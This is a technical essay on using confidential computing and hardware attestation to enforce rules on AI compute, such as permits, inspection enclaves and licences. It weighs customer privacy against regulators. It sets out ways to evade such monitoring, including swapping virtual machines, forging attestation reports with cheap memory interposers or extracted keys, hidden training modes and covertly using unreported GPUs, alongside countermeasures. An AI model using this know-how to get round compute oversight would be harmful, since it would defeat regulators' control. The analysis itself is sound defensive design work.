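| Customer's virtual machine | Programs, data and launches in that machine | Take control of the software that holds the session keys | Anyone able to modify the driver and operating system |
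| Separate inspection enclave | Whatever the customer submits | Run a different program from the one inspected | Anyone |
| GPU firmware | Potentially everything that reaches the GPU | Exploit a flaw in the firmware | NVIDIA |

A checker in **the customer's virtual machine** can follow a job as it runs, so it can apply rules about the order of launches or the total amount of computing. The checker can be a monitor that runs above the customer's operating system, as in Honeycomb. Or the rule-setter could require a locked image, a fixed copy of the operating system, driver and checker that gives the customer no administrator access. A locked image needs fewer changes to NVIDIA's software, but every part of the operating system that could reach the session keys has to be secure.

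The customer can send the program to a separate inspection enclave, a protected environment on another machine that inspects the program and issues a signed permit. The inspection can take hours and use large analysis tools because it doesn't hold up a GPU. The enclave doesn't need the hospital's patient scans, only the program and perhaps the model. The same permit can cover thousands of runs. But it applies only to the program the enclave inspected, so something else has to confirm that the customer is running that program.

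The check could run in the GPU's firmware. The GPU already decrypts the work and is inside the customer's trust boundary. Every route for code ends at the GPU, including the copy engines and the links from other GPUs. The GPU's attestation report also covers its firmware, so a rule-setter could verify that the check was present.

A firmware check would still need new features. The copy engines decrypt data in hardware and write it straight to protected memory, so the firmware may never handle the customer's code. The firmware would have to hash the code in memory before the first launch and then block any changes to it, because an approved kernel could otherwise overwrite it with forbidden code. The H100's management processors run only firmware signed by NVIDIA, so only NVIDIA could add these features, and outsiders can't currently audit the result.

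Some checks can run on a GPU without changes to the firmware. *SAGE* describes a software method for proving that code on an A100 is intact without relying on secrets stored in the hardware. This could help confirm which program is running, but someone would still have to decide whether that program is allowed.

### A permit, step by step

These locations can be combined. In the following procedure, a separate enclave inspects the hospital's program, a loader in the hospital's virtual machine enforces the permit, and an admission processor on the link makes sure the hospital uses that loader. No one appears to have built the whole system.

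Let *P* be everything that determines what the job does: the GPU kernels, the model's weights, the CPU program that launches the kernels, and its settings. A permit that covered only the kernels would be too weak, because the same kernels can be used for both training and inference.

1. The rule-setter publishes the code of the inspection enclave and of a locked virtual machine image, along with their measurements. The hospital, or an auditor it trusts, examines both.
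2. The inspection enclave produces an attestation report that contains its measurement and a new public key. The hospital checks the report and sends *P* over an encrypted channel.
3. If *P* passes, the enclave erases it and returns a permit:

   *permit = signature(H(P), version of the rules, expiry date)*

Here *H(P)* is a hash of *P*. The three signed values are sent with the signature.
4. The hospital starts a virtual machine from the locked image. The driver inside checks the GPU's attestation report and begins the key exchange. As in the textbook version, it picks a secret *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p* to the GPU.
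5. The admission processor lets the key exchange through but blocks everything after it. The virtual machine sends the processor an attestation report containing the measurement of the locked image and the value *g^a* mod *p*.
6. The processor checks that the measurement is on its list and that the value matches the one that crossed the link. It also checks the GPU's signed reply. If all three checks pass, it opens the link for that session.
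7. The hospital sends *P* and the permit to the loader, which verifies the enclave's signature and the expiry date, hashes *P*, and compares the result with the permit. If the hashes match, the loader runs *P* and accepts no more code.
8. The hospital sends its scans to the virtual machine and receives the diagnoses.

Including *g^a* mod *p* in the report prevents a dishonest customer from substituting one virtual machine for another. Without it, the customer could start two virtual machines, one from the locked image and one with unrestricted software, then use the first to supply a valid report and the second to open the session with the GPU. With the value included, the report is valid only for a session that the locked machine opened. The second machine doesn't have *a*, so it can't derive the session keys. Trask and colleagues use a similar method to connect a user's encrypted channel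 to the software that the user has checked.

The final hash comparison has to take place in the virtual machine or on the GPU. If the admission processor tried to enforce the permit itself, the customer could present a valid permit for *P* and then send an encrypted copy of a forbidden program *P′*. The processor has only the ciphertext, so it could not compute *H(P′)* to detect that the program doesn't match the permit.

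The processor can confirm only that the session belongs to an approved environment. Once it has opened the link, it has to accept every encrypted message in that session and rely on the loader to reject forbidden programs. The check still prevents the customer from using the GPU through a virtual machine that has no loader. The host operator could do the same check in software if the rule-setter trusted it.

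The loader can also send the processor signed messages while a job runs. For a rule that limits training size, the loader might report a running count of operations, and the processor could close the link when the count reached the limit. The processor would have to accept the count without checking it, just as it accepts the loader's decision to run *P*.

Some ordinary AI software would need changes to work under this system. PyTorch can generate new kernels while a program runs, which the loader would reject, so developers would have to generate them all in advance. The inspection enclave would also have to check for programs that change their behaviour based on their input. For example, a model server could have a hidden training mode that starts when it receives a certain message.

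### How the trust boundary changes

In this procedure, the admission processor never receives the session keys, so it is no longer inside the customer's trust boundary. An attacker who compromised it could block permitted jobs or open the link for unapproved environments, but couldn't read the scans or change the diagnoses.

In exchange, the customer has to trust the inspection enclave with *P* and the loader with everything. A faulty inspection enclave could leak the hospital's model, and a faulty loader could also leak the scans, since it runs in the same virtual machine. The customer can examine the code of both before sending anything, and can use their attestation reports to check that the same code is running. The customer also has to trust the maker of the inspection enclave's CPU, which may not be the company that made the customer's own CPU.

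If the check runs inside the customer's protected environment, the rule-setter must also rely on the CPU's attestation, the locked image, the driver and the loader. With a processor that reads the traffic, it doesn't matter to the rule-setter what software the customer runs on the CPU. An attacker who extracted a CPU's attestation key could fake the report in step 5. Designers built confidential virtual machines mainly to protect customers from the host, but here the customer is also a possible attacker. The customer chooses the program and the inputs, and may have months to look for a flaw that gives it administrator access and, with it, the session keys.

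A monitor that runs above the operating system reduces this risk, because a flaw in Linux alone would no longer be enough to reach the keys. Honeycomb's trusted software has about 83,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.5 million for the parts of Linux that an ordinary system relies on, including the GPU driver. Someone will still probably find flaws in any of these components eventually. The rule-setter would then have to remove the old measurement from the admission processor's list, and customers would have to restart their work on a corrected image before the processor opened the link again.

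## What confidentiality does the customer keep once an inspector is trusted?

An inspector has to read the hospital's program to decide whether it may run, and in some designs the inspector can also read the patient scans. The hospital may still be able to hide this material from the rule-setter, because the inspector is code, which can read an entire model and send out only "accept" or "reject".

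Two AI services already check private content in roughly this way. Google's Private AI Compute handles requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a report on an audit of the service by the security company NCC Group, describes safety modules that run in a protected environment and check each response against Google's policies. WhatsApp's Private Processing, which summarizes messages and suggests wording, uses models that classify their inputs. According to Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated in October 2026), Meta can't see the classifications. The size of the traffic to and from the classifiers is also hidden from Meta, because it could hint at the result.

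A rule-setter needs at least the verdict to come out, and even that can reveal more than it seems to.

### What a one-bit verdict can reveal

With a fixed rule, a verdict reveals very little. A yes-or-no verdict carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits on average if 99% of jobs pass.

It reveals more if the rule-setter can change the rule and check the same model again. Suppose the rule rejects any model with more than a certain number of parameters, and the rule-setter wants to know how many parameters a company's secret model has. It knows only that the number is between 1 billion and 1 trillion. To find it to within 1%, the rule-setter divides that range into steps, each 1% larger than the last:

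*number of steps = ln(1000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 694*

A well-chosen threshold rules out half of the remaining steps, so the number of verdicts needed is log₂(694) ≈ 9.4, or ten in practice. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the search would go like this:

| Verdict | Threshold (billions) | Answer | Remaining range (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | Reject | 31.6 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 177.8 | Accept | 31.6 to 177.8 |
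| 3 | 75.0 | Accept | 31.6 to 75.0 |
| 4 | 48.7 | Reject | 48.7 to 75.0 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 69.6 | Reject | 69.6 to 70.1 |

Six of the ten answers are rejections, so the company would notice if each rejection stopped its work. It might not notice if the inspector only reported violations and let the job continue. A company that loads the same model every day would generate ten answers in ten days.

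The length of the encrypted traffic already gives some indication of a model's size, but the same search also works for numbers that the traffic doesn't reveal, such as how many patients are in a dataset.

A rule-setter who could write any rule could learn a secret one bit at a time, for example by rejecting the job if the first bit of a password is 1. Learning a 256-bit encryption key would take 256 verdicts. Copying a 16-gigabyte model, which contains 128 billion bits, would take about 15 million years at one verdict an hour. One verdict per job therefore protects a model's weights very well, but it doesn't protect short secrets unless something also limits the rules.

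### Verdicts on kernels, reasons, timings and logs

The protection gets much weaker if the inspector reports on each kernel separately. NanoGPT, the small training program in the Honeycomb tests, has 73 kernels, so separate verdicts could reveal up to 73 bits, as well as the number of kernels. If the inspector reported on every launch, a malicious checker could put one bit in each verdict and, at Honeycomb's maximum of 40,000 launches a second, send out the 16-gigabyte model in 37 days.

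An inspector can check every kernel, combine the results inside the protected environment, and release only one verdict for the whole job.

Rejection reasons create a similar problem. A reason such as "over the limit by 12%" reveals the model's size in one answer. Even a code for one of 16 reasons can carry four bits. The customer needs to know why a job failed, so the inspector could send the customer the full reason over an encrypted channel and send the rule-setter only the verdict.

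The time an inspector takes can also reveal confidential information. Hashing a 160-gigabyte model takes about ten times as long as hashing a 16-gigabyte one, so a verdict released as soon as it is ready reveals the model's approximate size. The inspector could instead release verdicts at fixed times, but this would delay small jobs. Anderson and colleagues found a timing problem in the part of Google's service that hides users' network addresses. If only one person was using the service at a given moment, Google could work out who had sent the request. Google replied that the large number of users makes such matches difficult.

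Error logs are harder to control because developers write them to be informative. Google disabled the memory dumps that programs normally produce when they crash, and demonstrated this to the auditors by crashing three programs during a screen share. However, Anderson and colleagues found that the crash investigation tool still displayed the programs' error output, which could include user data. Google said that its systems remove everything except fixed text from these messages, but the auditors could not verify this.

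Meta exports a log message only if it matches a pattern on an approved list, and the list is part of the software that users' phones verify. It also limits how often engineers can run some diagnostic commands. Even so, it collects GPU utilization, memory use, temperature and power draw from the protected machines, and readings like these can reveal the type of workload. Meta says it releases system readings only at a time resolution it considers safe, but doesn't say what that resolution is.

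The customer's own device can also leak data. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a summary of an audit by the security company Trail of Bits, lists 28 findings. One, rated low severity, was that the phone app could log sensitive data about AI requests.

### Checking what the inspector does

The hospital can't rely on any of these limits unless it knows what the inspecting code does. If the rule-setter publishes the source code, the hospital or its auditor can check it for outputs other than the verdict. But the running code may differ from the published code, and the hash in an attestation report doesn't show which source code a program was built from.

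Reproducible builds solve this problem. The developers fix every input to the compilation, including the exact versions of the compiler and libraries, so that anyone who compiles the source code gets the same program and the same hash. Most software doesn't yet meet this standard (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). A common substitute is a build service, such as GitHub's, which signs a statement that a program came from particular source code, but the customer then has to trust that service.

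The hash must also cover everything that can change how the program behaves. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that WhatsApp's system loaded some configuration files after taking its measurements. A malicious Meta employee could have used one of these files to load code that copied every message to another server, and the attestation report would still have looked valid. Meta now strictly limits what the files can contain.

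The same mistake in an inspector would be serious even if nobody added malicious code. If the size threshold were in an unmeasured file, the rule-setter could run the whole ten-step search without changing the hash.

A customer also needs to know which hash to expect. Otherwise, the rule-setter could publish a harmless version and give one customer a different version that leaks. A public log prevents this by permanently recording the hash of every version, and the customer's software refuses to send anything to a version that isn't in the log. A harmful version can still be logged, but it can't remain secret, and somebody has to examine each new version before customers use it.

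Some rule-setters will want to keep part of the rules secret, such as the patterns in a scan for forbidden code. Readers of the log can then see that the list of patterns has changed, but not what the rule-setter added. A rule-setter can, however, publish a list of approved programs in full, because knowing what is on it doesn't help anyone get a different program past the check.

### Who can change the rules?

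The log makes a ten-step search visible, but it doesn't prevent one. The inspecting code could prevent it by allowing only a few thresholds. If it allows only thresholds of 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, repeated changes can reveal only which of three size ranges a model is in. The code could also allow only one change a year, so that a full search would take nine years, but this would delay changes that the rule-setter had a good reason to make.

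FlexHEG relies mainly on shared control. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor should accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. If the rule is five of seven, one government can't tighten the restrictions by itself, and any three parties can block a change. Customers can veto an update only if they hold at least *n − k + 1* of the signing keys. Otherwise, *k* other parties can approve a change without them.

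Two details of the proposal could weaken this protection. Petrie and Aarne say that an update to the whole system might need a large majority, while a smaller majority could approve changes to a setting within a fixed range. The search for a model's size requires only changes to a setting, so the smaller majority might be enough. An update can also change who approves later updates, so a majority that agreed once could remove the parties most likely to object next time.

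The customer also can't rule out that the parties have secretly signed a second version of an update. A signature is enough to prove that a party signed an update, but it is much harder to prove that a party didn't sign one. Petrie and Aarne think that would probably take evidence from every device that holds the signing key. Requiring updates to be publicly logged as well as signed would help, because the processor would then reject a secret version even if it had enough signatures.

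### How far deployed services have got

Apple, Google and WhatsApp all use some of these safeguards in AI services for the public. Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (mid-2026) that it was extending its service from its own chips to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud, using NVIDIA's confidential mode. Google's own service, described in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), runs on Google's chips, and WhatsApp uses H100s.

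| Service and date of description | What outsiders can examine | What they can't, or can't yet |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute, mid-2026 | All compiled programs, which Apple promised to publish, and live servers in a research mode | Apple planned to phase in the full protections on Google's cloud over the summer |
| Google's Private AI Compute, November 2025 | Hashes of application programs, which Google publishes before using them | The attestation evidence, which Google planned to open to experts later |
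| WhatsApp's Private Processing, October 2026 | Programs, lists of withdrawn versions and the identities of approved machines | Models and the standing instructions given to them |

Google Cloud adds that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host machines, so that outsiders can inspect that layer too.

WhatsApp's log is a useful model for a rule-setter because it covers the thresholds for Meta's integrity checks as well as programs, so a change to a threshold leaves a trace. But Cloudflare maintains the log as a simple list, without the Merkle tree (a structure of linked hashes) that would let outsiders verify that nobody had altered earlier entries. Meta also gives the programs only to eligible researchers, who may have to wait about 90 days if a program contains a security fix that its supplier wants to keep quiet. By then, users may have been sending messages to that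 version for weeks.

Before launch, the audit found 28 issues, eight of which Trail of Bits rated as high severity. Meta fully fixed 16, partly fixed four, and chose not to fix the remaining eight, all of which were minor. Trail of Bits says full reproducibility is still difficult to achieve.

New features can also increase what leaves the protected environment. When a WhatsApp user's question needs recent information, the model may send up to five web searches of up to 100 characters each. These go to Meta and then to a search engine as plaintext. Users can see the searches and turn the feature off, but a total of 500 characters could hold much more private information than a one-bit verdict.

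In all three cases, the company that runs the service also controls the software that checks whether the service can be trusted. Apple's devices accept only versions that Apple has approved. WhatsApp's app checks for Cloudflare's signature, but Meta writes the app. In Google's service, the phone trusts a key that Google's internal systems release to a server after checking its software. Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google's design protects users well against a malicious employee, but that Google as a whole could still expose their data if it decided to. heise online's *WhatsApp's AI writing help promises maximum data protection* reports that, according to two audits of WhatsApp, users similarly have to trust that Meta isn't colluding with its partners and that the closed parts contain no backdoors.

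A business that rents GPUs is in a better position than a phone user because it can write its own checking software, keep its own list of acceptable versions, and pay an auditor to examine each new version. It still depends on the attestation hardware, which attackers have broken before.

### Could a later order widen the inspection?

These safeguards help hold an inspector to its published rules, but they protect much less against a government that lawfully changes those rules. Security researchers have already debated this problem with phones.

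In August 2021, Apple proposed that iPhones check photos against a list of known child abuse images before backing them up to iCloud. This is a form of client-side scanning, in which a device searches its owner's files before encrypting or after decrypting them. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bugs in our Pockets* that only a policy decision would stop such a system from searching for other images, and that a software update would be enough to make it search text as well. They note that the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia already had laws that let them order companies to redirect existing scanners.

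The main example is Green Dam, a program that China required on all new PCs from 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. It had a bug that let any website the user visited take over the computer.

A workload inspector could be repurposed in the same way. A checker that reads jobs to find forbidden training runs could, after an update, search users' prompts for political content. The direct customers are mostly companies, but a chatbot company's GPUs process messages from millions of people. If a government later wanted to read those messages, the necessary hardware, legal powers and update system would already exist.

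Some people who replied to Gloria Z's post in 2026 had the same fear. One argued that monitoring that protects privacy could easily become monitoring that destroys it, and that agencies wanting the second kind would overwhelm the people who wanted the first. Another objected that companies have used trusted hardware against users for decades to enforce copy protection and their own business models. A third wanted new GPUs to run only centrally approved software, much as iPhones run only approved apps, but this reader's examples of how such control might have come about included preventing criticism of the government.

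Gloria Z suggests that verification and privacy may not conflict, because rules can apply to a process without anyone collecting the content. For example, a rule could require every request to an AI model to pass through a safety filter and an access check. An auditor would verify that the approved software was running, but would never see the requests. If the filter flagged a message, a second private AI system could decide how to handle it. She adds that the same kind of audit could check that a government wasn't misusing AI for surveillance.

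This is a good answer to the claim that inspection has to involve collecting data, but a weaker answer to the claim that someone will widen the inspection later. A safety filter has to read every message even if it stores none of them, so a small change to its code could make it report them. Abelson and colleagues similarly argue that phone scanners would need only a minor change to search files the user never meant to share.

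The answer works better for rules that don't require the inspector to read users' data. In the permit procedure, the inspection enclave receives the hospital's program but never its scans. Adding a secret entry to a list wouldn't give the rule-setter access to the scans. The rule-setter would also have to change the loader, which would change the measurement of the locked image and alert the hospital. Abelson and colleagues recommend limits of this kind on what any scanning system can search, which parts of memory it can reach, and who sets the targets and receives the alerts.

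How much privacy a customer loses to an inspector also depends on how much the customer had before. One commenter on the post pointed out that people who use ordinary AI services already share personal details with a large company and have little protection against misuse. A confidential service with a limited inspector would be an improvement for them, but a hospital that already runs its own model in confidential mode would lose some privacy.

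### Can a customer refuse a new version?

Attestation gives customers another defence. If the rule-setter releases a version of the inspector that examines more, its hash changes, and the customer's software can refuse to send it anything. The rule-setter can't widen the inspection secretly, provided that the measurement covers the rules and the attestation is sound. Anderson and colleagues expect a similar benefit at Google. A court could order Google and its network partners to work together to identify a user, but outsiders could probably detect this once they can check which programs are running.

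Whether customers can realistically refuse an update depends on how updates reach them. Petrie and Aarne describe two arrangements for flexHEG. In the first, the operator chooses whether to install an update, and the processor's certificates show which set of rules it applies. A customer can keep the old version and continue working, although a government or business partner may stop accepting the old certificates.

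In the second, the chip needs a regularly renewed licence that specifies a minimum version. If licences last three months, a customer who rejects an update can keep using the chip for up to three months before it stops. Shorter licences would let the rule-setter enforce changes sooner and leave the customer less time to object or move elsewhere. If the law required the same inspector on every suitable chip, the customer could not avoid that inspector by moving.

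Under mandatory inspection, a customer can protect its data only by giving up the service. The hospital could keep its scans from the new inspector, but it would lose the diagnoses. Few companies that depend on AI could go without it for long. They would at least know that the rules had changed, and could challenge the change in court or in public before sending more data. A secret list of targets would remove much of this advantage, because customers would know that something had changed but not what to object to.

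Petrie and Aarne discuss making refusal more practical by giving the chip a permanent fallback version that no later update can remove and that lets it keep running at reduced speed. A customer who rejected the new rules could then carry on under the old ones. The speed is hard to choose, because customers can ignore new rules if the fallback is too fast, while a very slow fallback is almost the same as none. A permanent version also can't receive security fixes without the customer's cooperation, so a dishonest customer who found a flaw in it could keep exploiting the flaw to avoid the rules.

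## How far can customer and regulator rely on hardware attestation?

A customer can refuse a changed inspector only if the attestation report is accurate, and the rule-setter depends on the same reports. In the permit procedure, for example, the admission processor opens the link because a signed report from the CPU shows that the hospital is using the locked image.

A forged report could lead the hospital to send its scans to a machine that only appears to be protected, or lead the regulator to let forbidden work run. A dishonest host would have a reason to deceive the hospital, as would a customer running forbidden work to deceive the regulator. The hospital might never learn of a leak, because it may leave no trace, but the regulator can compare reports with outside evidence, such as power draw, and may catch a false one later.

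### Whom each side has to trust

| Trusted party | What the customer needs from it | What the rule-setter needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| CPU maker (Intel or AMD) | Keeps the host out of the virtual machine | Reports correctly which software the virtual machine started with |
| NVIDIA | Keeps session keys and decrypted data inside the GPU | Certifies only genuine GPUs |
| Certificate and revocation services | Reject chips whose keys have leaked | Reject chips whose keys have leaked |
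| Authors of closed firmware | Leave no hidden way to read the work | Leave no way to alter a report |
| Maker of any added inspector | Doesn't leak the work | Doesn't let forbidden work through |

NVIDIA appears in several of these rows. It certifies the GPU's keys and publishes the reference values, so it supplies both the evidence and the standard for judging it. In a treaty between rival states, one side might also worry that the other could order NVIDIA to revoke its chips' certificates.

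Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle sign a valid report for any software without having the chip. Reber writes on NVIDIA's behalf in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it for the closed parts of the chip.

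Relying on NVIDIA's reference values can also cause false alarms. NVIDIA repaired some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changed the measurements in their reports. With some versions of driver 550, these genuine GPUs could fail attestation. NVIDIA says this was not a security flaw, but a regulator who treated every failed attestation as a violation would have accused innocent customers.

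### What NVIDIA's threat model covers

Nertney and Mandakolathur say confidential mode is meant to resist software attacks, "basic physical attacks", cryptographic attacks, rollback to old software versions, and replay of old data. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and anything that only stops the work from running.

In the threat model Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker can monitor and change traffic on the PCIe link, try to install other firmware, move a GPU from one virtual machine to another, or pull it out of the server. The model excludes attacks that open the chip's package to probe the connections or memory inside. The researchers consider such attacks difficult and very likely to destroy the chip.

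One of NVIDIA's stated goals is that devices inserted on "buses such as PCIe and DDR memory" can't leak code or data. DDR is the server's main memory, attached to the CPU, and it holds the customer's virtual machine. NVIDIA relies on the CPU makers to protect it, but Intel and AMD both exclude this type of physical attack from their threat models. A customer who read only NVIDIA's document could expect protection that neither CPU maker promises.

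Some research on AI verification makes the same exclusions. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for proving properties of large AI models to outsiders, assumes that the H100's hardware is trustworthy. It excludes physical GPU swaps and attacks on memory buses.

### Why possession matters more for governance

These exclusions are easier to justify for a hospital that rents a GPU from a large cloud company. An attacker would have to get equipment into a guarded building and attach it to the right kind of server. The cloud company would want to prevent this because customers would leave if they found out.

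Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, doesn't accept the exclusion even here, arguing that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to withstand. He has a point, since many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator, who has physical access to the server.

The exclusion of physical attacks is much harder to defend for governance. If a treaty limits what a state may train in its own data centres, that state controls the building, the guards and the cameras, and can work on a chip for months. The risk of destroying a GPU might deter a thief who wants one customer's data, but an owner with 10,000 GPUs can afford to ruin a few. Gloria Z accepts that cameras and locked cages deter physical attacks in normal use, but calls key extraction "relatively low-hanging fruit" in a treaty scenario. She adds that a state might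 have influence over the chipmakers.

### Attacks on the CPU's side of attestation

Since 2025, researchers have shown that physical attacks on the CPU's protections are cheap. WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) and Battering RAM (KU Leuven and Birmingham) affected servers with DDR4 memory. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment at $50 to $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the newer DDR5 memory that also cost less than $1,000.

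Three attacks published in 2026 affect AMD processors and need no physical access. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) describes a flaw that lets a host interfere with a confidential virtual machine without reading its memory. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describe attacks that forged attestation reports.

| Attack | Access needed | Products | What the researchers showed | Vendor's response |
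|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Loss of secrets from SGX; broken SEV-SNP attestation | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical, plus control of the host's software | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Forged Intel reports; signing keys taken from a program in an AMD confidential virtual machine | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |
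| StackWarp, January 2026 | Software only | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Interference with programs in confidential virtual machines | AMD published an advisory |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Software only | AMD SEV-SNP | Reading and changing protected memory; forged reports | AMD acknowledged the flaw |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, May 2026 | Software only | AMD EPYC Milan | Forged reports for any firmware version | AMD published a notice on MilanLaunchy |

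TEE.fail has the most direct consequences for GPUs. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU work with no protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation, without breaking the GPU. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, and a forged CPU report made the combination look valid. A hospital that trusted these reports would have sent its decryption key to an unprotected machine.

An admission processor would detect a GPU report that belonged to another session, because the GPU's signed reply passes over the processor's own link. It would not detect a false CPU report, so a customer could open the session from an unrestricted virtual machine and send anything.

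With an Intel key stolen from one machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports on any CPU. A regulator that accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip could therefore be misled about a whole data centre by one stolen key. Recording which chip's key signed each report would help, because the same chip's key should not appear on reports from a thousand servers.

Neither CPU maker has offered a fix. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation. Intel had made its memory encryption weaker than in earlier chips so that it could cover up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that an update can't change this encryption, which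 is built into the chip. They therefore expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### When an update can't restore trust

Vendors treat software-only attacks as in scope and normally respond with new firmware. The verifier then rejects reports from the old version. Shen and Qin's result is unusual because it defeats this remedy on the chips they tested.

AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key, so that a thief who steals an old version's key can't forge reports for a newer one. The chip starts from a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly. In simplified form, the seed for version *v* is

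*seed(v) = H applied (255 − v) times to the root seed*

Version 10 receives a seed that the chip has hashed 245 times, and version 11 receives one hashed 244 times. Version 11 can compute version 10's seed by hashing once more, but version 10 can't feasibly compute version 11's, because that would require reversing the hash.

Someone who has the root seed can compute the seed for every version, including versions that AMD hasn't released yet. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP. New firmware can't change the root seed, so a report from a compromised chip would look up to date. A verifier can't tell which chips have had their seeds extracted. A cautious regulator would have to stop accepting Milan reports, or accept them only from machines that had stayed in trusted hands.

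### Findings on the GPU's confidential mode

None of the attacks in the table extracted a key from an NVIDIA GPU. The published findings on the GPU's confidential mode are less serious than those attacks, but far fewer outsiders have studied it.

Besides the leaks of sizes and timings, Gu and colleagues found two ways a host might interfere with the GPU's management. By changing pointers in the plaintext queue headers, a host could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder management requests. It could also tamper with the unprotected signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory. They call the overall effect a partial loss of integrity. They don't report recovering any customer's code or data, and neither weakness involves the attestation key. They told NVIDIA about both but mention no fix in the main text of their 2026 paper.

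The larger danger to the GPU probably comes from the CPU. The confidential virtual machine fully controls how the GPU is set up, so Gu and colleagues say that compromising the virtual machine in any way also undermines the GPU's protection. They cite eight papers on security flaws in AMD's technology and four on Intel's.

### Can anyone audit the hardware?

Gloria Z argues that hardware auditability is the biggest problem for using trusted execution environments in AI governance. Outsiders can check open-source software by rebuilding it, but they can't do this with a chip because its design, supply chain and factory are closed to them. A regulator might send an auditor into the factory, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

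The keys are even harder to check, because AMD, Intel and NVIDIA generate or certify the keys in their own chips, and inspecting a finished chip cannot show that nobody kept a copy of the keys. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors based in one country.

One reader who replied to her post disagreed, arguing that Linux is harder to audit than the hardware because it is orders of magnitude more complex. The reader added that designers keep chips simpler because a company can't patch one after it leaves the factory, short of a recall like Intel's of its faulty Pentium processors. The reader also thought the designs needn't be public, since a law could require vendors to show them to outside experts under confidentiality agreements, and that it would matter more for a design to be easy to analyze than to be public.

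The reader is probably right that experts could review the security parts of a chip more easily than all of Linux. A private review might have found the flaw in how Milan protects its root seed. But because a chip can't be patched, any flaw the experts miss stays for the chip's lifetime. A review also wouldn't have prevented TEE.fail, because Intel knew how its memory encryption worked and had decided that physical attacks were out of scope. Gloria Z's argument is strongest on two things that a good design can't show: whether the factory built it faithfully and who has copies of the keys.

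### Which remedies address which failures?

| Remedy | Owner tampers with the hardware | Flaw in the firmware or design | Vendor is dishonest or loses its keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Helps, for parts inside it | No help | No help |
| Several independent vendors | Helps only if one method doesn't work on all of them | Helps, unless they share the flaw | Helps, unless they collude |
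| Open root of trust | Little help | Makes flaws easier to find | Exposes the design, but not copies of keys |
| Physical inspection | Helps, if seals protect the chips between visits | No help | Helps a little, if experts take sample chips apart |

The permit procedure relies on a report from the server's CPU, and TEE.fail targeted the memory beside the CPU. An enclosure around only the AI chip and its guarantee processor, like flexHEG's, would therefore not prevent the attack. Either the enclosure has to include the CPU and its memory, or the check has to move to a chip inside the enclosure.

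**Independent vendors** help only if their chips confirm the same fact. A confidential GPU server already uses two vendors, but the CPU vouches for the virtual machine and the GPU vouches for itself, so a failure of either can be enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each vendor's attestation has a 5% chance of failing in a year, independently of the other's. The chance that at least one fails is

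*1 − 0.95² = 9.75%*

If chips from two vendors each measured the same software, and the rule-setter required both reports to match, both would have to fail:

*0.05² = 0.25%*

In practice, failures of different vendors' hardware aren't independent. TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD, so an owner with physical access could perhaps defeat two vendors' protections with much the same equipment. Adding a second vendor protects better against a stolen key or a dishonest company than against such an owner.

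**Open roots of trust** are small security chips, or parts of chips, with published designs. Gloria Z lists OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and notes that some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already contain open designs. With an open design, rival governments could examine the component that signs the attestation reports, though she says fabrication is still opaque. For the keys, she suggests physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's identity from tiny manufacturing variations, so the vendor doesn't have to generate a secret and put it in the chip. Someone would still have to record which identities belong to genuine chips.

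Physical inspection addresses the problem of possession most directly. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, and that a stricter version accepts only named CPUs in places known to be safe. This suits the hospital, which mainly wants to know that its data is going to a reputable cloud. A regulator gains less from knowing where the machines are if the chips' owner controls the building. It would need to seal the machines before the owner could extract any keys, because a key stolen earlier would still work, and then return to check the seals.

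Inspectors can also look for chips that send no reports. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations a second, whose owner secretly uses 1% of the capacity. Even if every report from the other 99% were accurate, the hidden 1% would do 10^17 operations a second and in about 116 days would reach 10^24, the strict training threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

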